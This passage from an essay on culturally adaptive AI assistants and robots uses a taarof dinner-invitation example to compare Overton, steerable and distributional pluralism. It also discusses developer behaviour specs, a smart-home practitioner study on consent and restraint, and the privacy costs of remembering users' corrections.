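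The Køge case is stronger evidence for visiting the place and asking people there than for the five principles. It also didn't test the full approach, in which the experts would have worked with the engineers from the start. A useful check on any consultation is to ask which requirements it changed. In Køge, it changed the requirement for the drink but not the one for the tray.

Even a good consultation describes people before they have lived with the machine. Ornelas and colleagues argue that designers can't explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot, because culture emerges from interaction. In 2014, Šabanović, Bennett and Lee made a related proposal for "culturally robust" robots, which would cope with varied cultural settings instead of matching one nation's supposed traits. On either view, designers have to leave some of the script open to change after release.

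### Three ways for a model to be pluralist

Developers of a language model can't spend a day with each user, so they have to train one model for people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. Suppose Navid asks an assistant whether he should simply say yes to his great-aunt's invitation.

- **Overton pluralism:** a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. The assistant explains that many hosts would welcome a plain yes, but that in families who practise taarof a guest declines first.
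- **Steerable pluralism:** the model follows a view that someone has chosen. If Navid says that his family practises taarof, the assistant advises him to decline and wait for her to insist.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many answers, the model gives each view as often as some population holds it.

Suppose 70% of the people who ask this question have families who prefer a plain yes, and 30% have families who expect a ritual refusal. The table shows how many would get the right advice if the assistant recommended the same one to everyone.

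| Assistant's behaviour | Plain-yes families | Ritual-refusal families | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always recommends a plain yes | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Matches the 70:30 split at random | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Follows the user's stated custom, which half of users give, and otherwise recommends a plain yes | 100% | 50% | 85% |

A model that matches the population, giving each answer in proportion to its popularity, gives the average user worse advice than one that always sides with the majority, because it picks each answer partly by chance. Matching makes more sense where variety itself matters, as when one model suggests phrases to millions of writers and could push them all toward the same wording.

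An answer that covers both customs would include the right advice for everyone, but Navid would have to know which custom his family follows. It also works only for advice, because when he asks for a message to send, the assistant has to draft either an acceptance or a refusal.

Depending on the approach, developers have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, or whether to match the population of Toronto, Iran or the world.

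Together, the experiments of Gohari Sadr and colleagues, Gupta and Buryi, and Borah and colleagues suggest that worked examples and explicit instructions steer a model more reliably than a country name or a user profile. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks and models. Still, Navid might get better results by showing his assistant two messages his family liked than by entering his nationality in a settings menu.

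The models Borah and colleagues tested were poor at distributional pluralism, since their answers gave little sign of where people disagreed. Sorensen and colleagues had already pointed to evidence that standard training can reduce this kind of pluralism. Borah and colleagues' test couldn't measure Overton pluralism, because the models had to choose between two options.

### What developers promise

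The leading developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and these leave much of a model's manner open to change. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank rules by who may override them and put many style rules at the lowest level, where a user's request or even the context can change them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets companies that build products on Claude adjust its default behaviour, and lets users adjust it further within the limits those companies set. It also tells Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

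These are statements of what the developers intend, and only tests can show how far the models comply. A right to override a default is also little use to someone who doesn't know the default exists. Many users of assistive systems never deal with the model's developer. A woman who talks to a companion doll gets the settings its manufacturer chose, and she may have no screen on which to change them.

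### Corrections at home

The same offer of help from a smart-home product can seem caring in one home and intrusive in another. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, most of whom worked on products for India and the UK. The title contrasts an organisation's policies, legal duties and safety standards ("rights") with a household's norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect ("rites").

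The practitioners described several ways to leave room for those norms. They limit what a system may do by itself and what it may learn about sensitive matters. They also make actions reversible, ask for explicit permission and obtain consent in stages. One interviewee compared giving a system more autonomy to a conversation: "You don't jump levels without letting people say no." A small permanent signal shows that the system is active, and users can ask for a fuller explanation.

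Vishwarupe and colleagues turn these practices into a five-phase guide. Teams fit the system's first interactions to local manners, protect its original restraint, introduce new autonomy gradually, make its behaviour easy to understand, and admit mistakes as well as fix them. Protecting restraint is easy to overlook. One practitioner described an assistant that came to feel pushy over successive releases although nothing had broken.

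The study reports what people in three large companies said about their own work. It includes no evidence from households, so it can't show that users felt more in control. Some of the practices could also backfire. Teams treated long silences as a sign of discomfort, but a silent user may be content, or too polite to complain. One practitioner described following data-protection law while softening the tone, but a notice about recording can become so gentle that people miss it.

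A writing assistant could combine these controls when helping Navid reply to his invitation. Before drafting, it could ask whether his great-aunt expects him to decline first. If it drafts without asking, it could tell him, in a note only he sees, that it has assumed she expects the customary first refusal and can write a plain yes instead. This would partly answer the complaint about false neutrality, because the assistant would present the refusal as one group's custom and not simply as "polite".

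If Navid corrects the draft, Bicchieri's definition suggests that the assistant should store the rule, the type of situation and the people among whom it holds. Storing only "He prefers plain answers" would be wrong, since he might want a plain yes for one cousin and the full ritual for his great-aunt. The record should also be easy to delete, because families change.

Navid can undo a setting, but not a message his great-aunt has already read. An assistant should therefore ask more readily before sending something than before suggesting it. Zhong and Hachisuka's limit of one question per draft is a reasonable model for this.

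### Questions, records and settings

All these controls take more effort for users whose manners differ from the default. They have to notice the mismatch, explain it and check that the system has understood, while other users have nothing to correct. Older users may have little energy for this work.

Remembering corrections also creates a record of private life. A list of when someone prays, what he eats and which relatives he defers to could reveal his religion and his family quarrels. In the Swiss nursing home, all the relatives interviewed objected to the robot having information about the family. The experts whom Abbo and colleagues consulted worried that data from care homes might reach insurers, and that people might behave less naturally if a robot constantly observed them. Navid's record would also describe his great-aunt without her consent.

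One bystander in the Swiss study suggested that the robot learn only from what people told it in conversation: "I am prepared to disclose what I tell." This is a good rule for tastes and family stories, but users will have to disclose more if the robot's default manners suit them poorly.

A settings menu avoids some of the questions, but it helps only those who open it. Suppose 30% of users have manners that differ from the default, and one in ten of them finds the right setting and changes it. That leaves 27% of all users with a script that doesn't suit them. If the assistant instead asks everyone once, when the matter first comes up, and 80% answer, the share falls to 6%. However, the 70% whom the default already suited also get a question they didn't need. That is a small burden for a dinner invitation, but it adds up if the assistant asks about every greeting, gift and apology.
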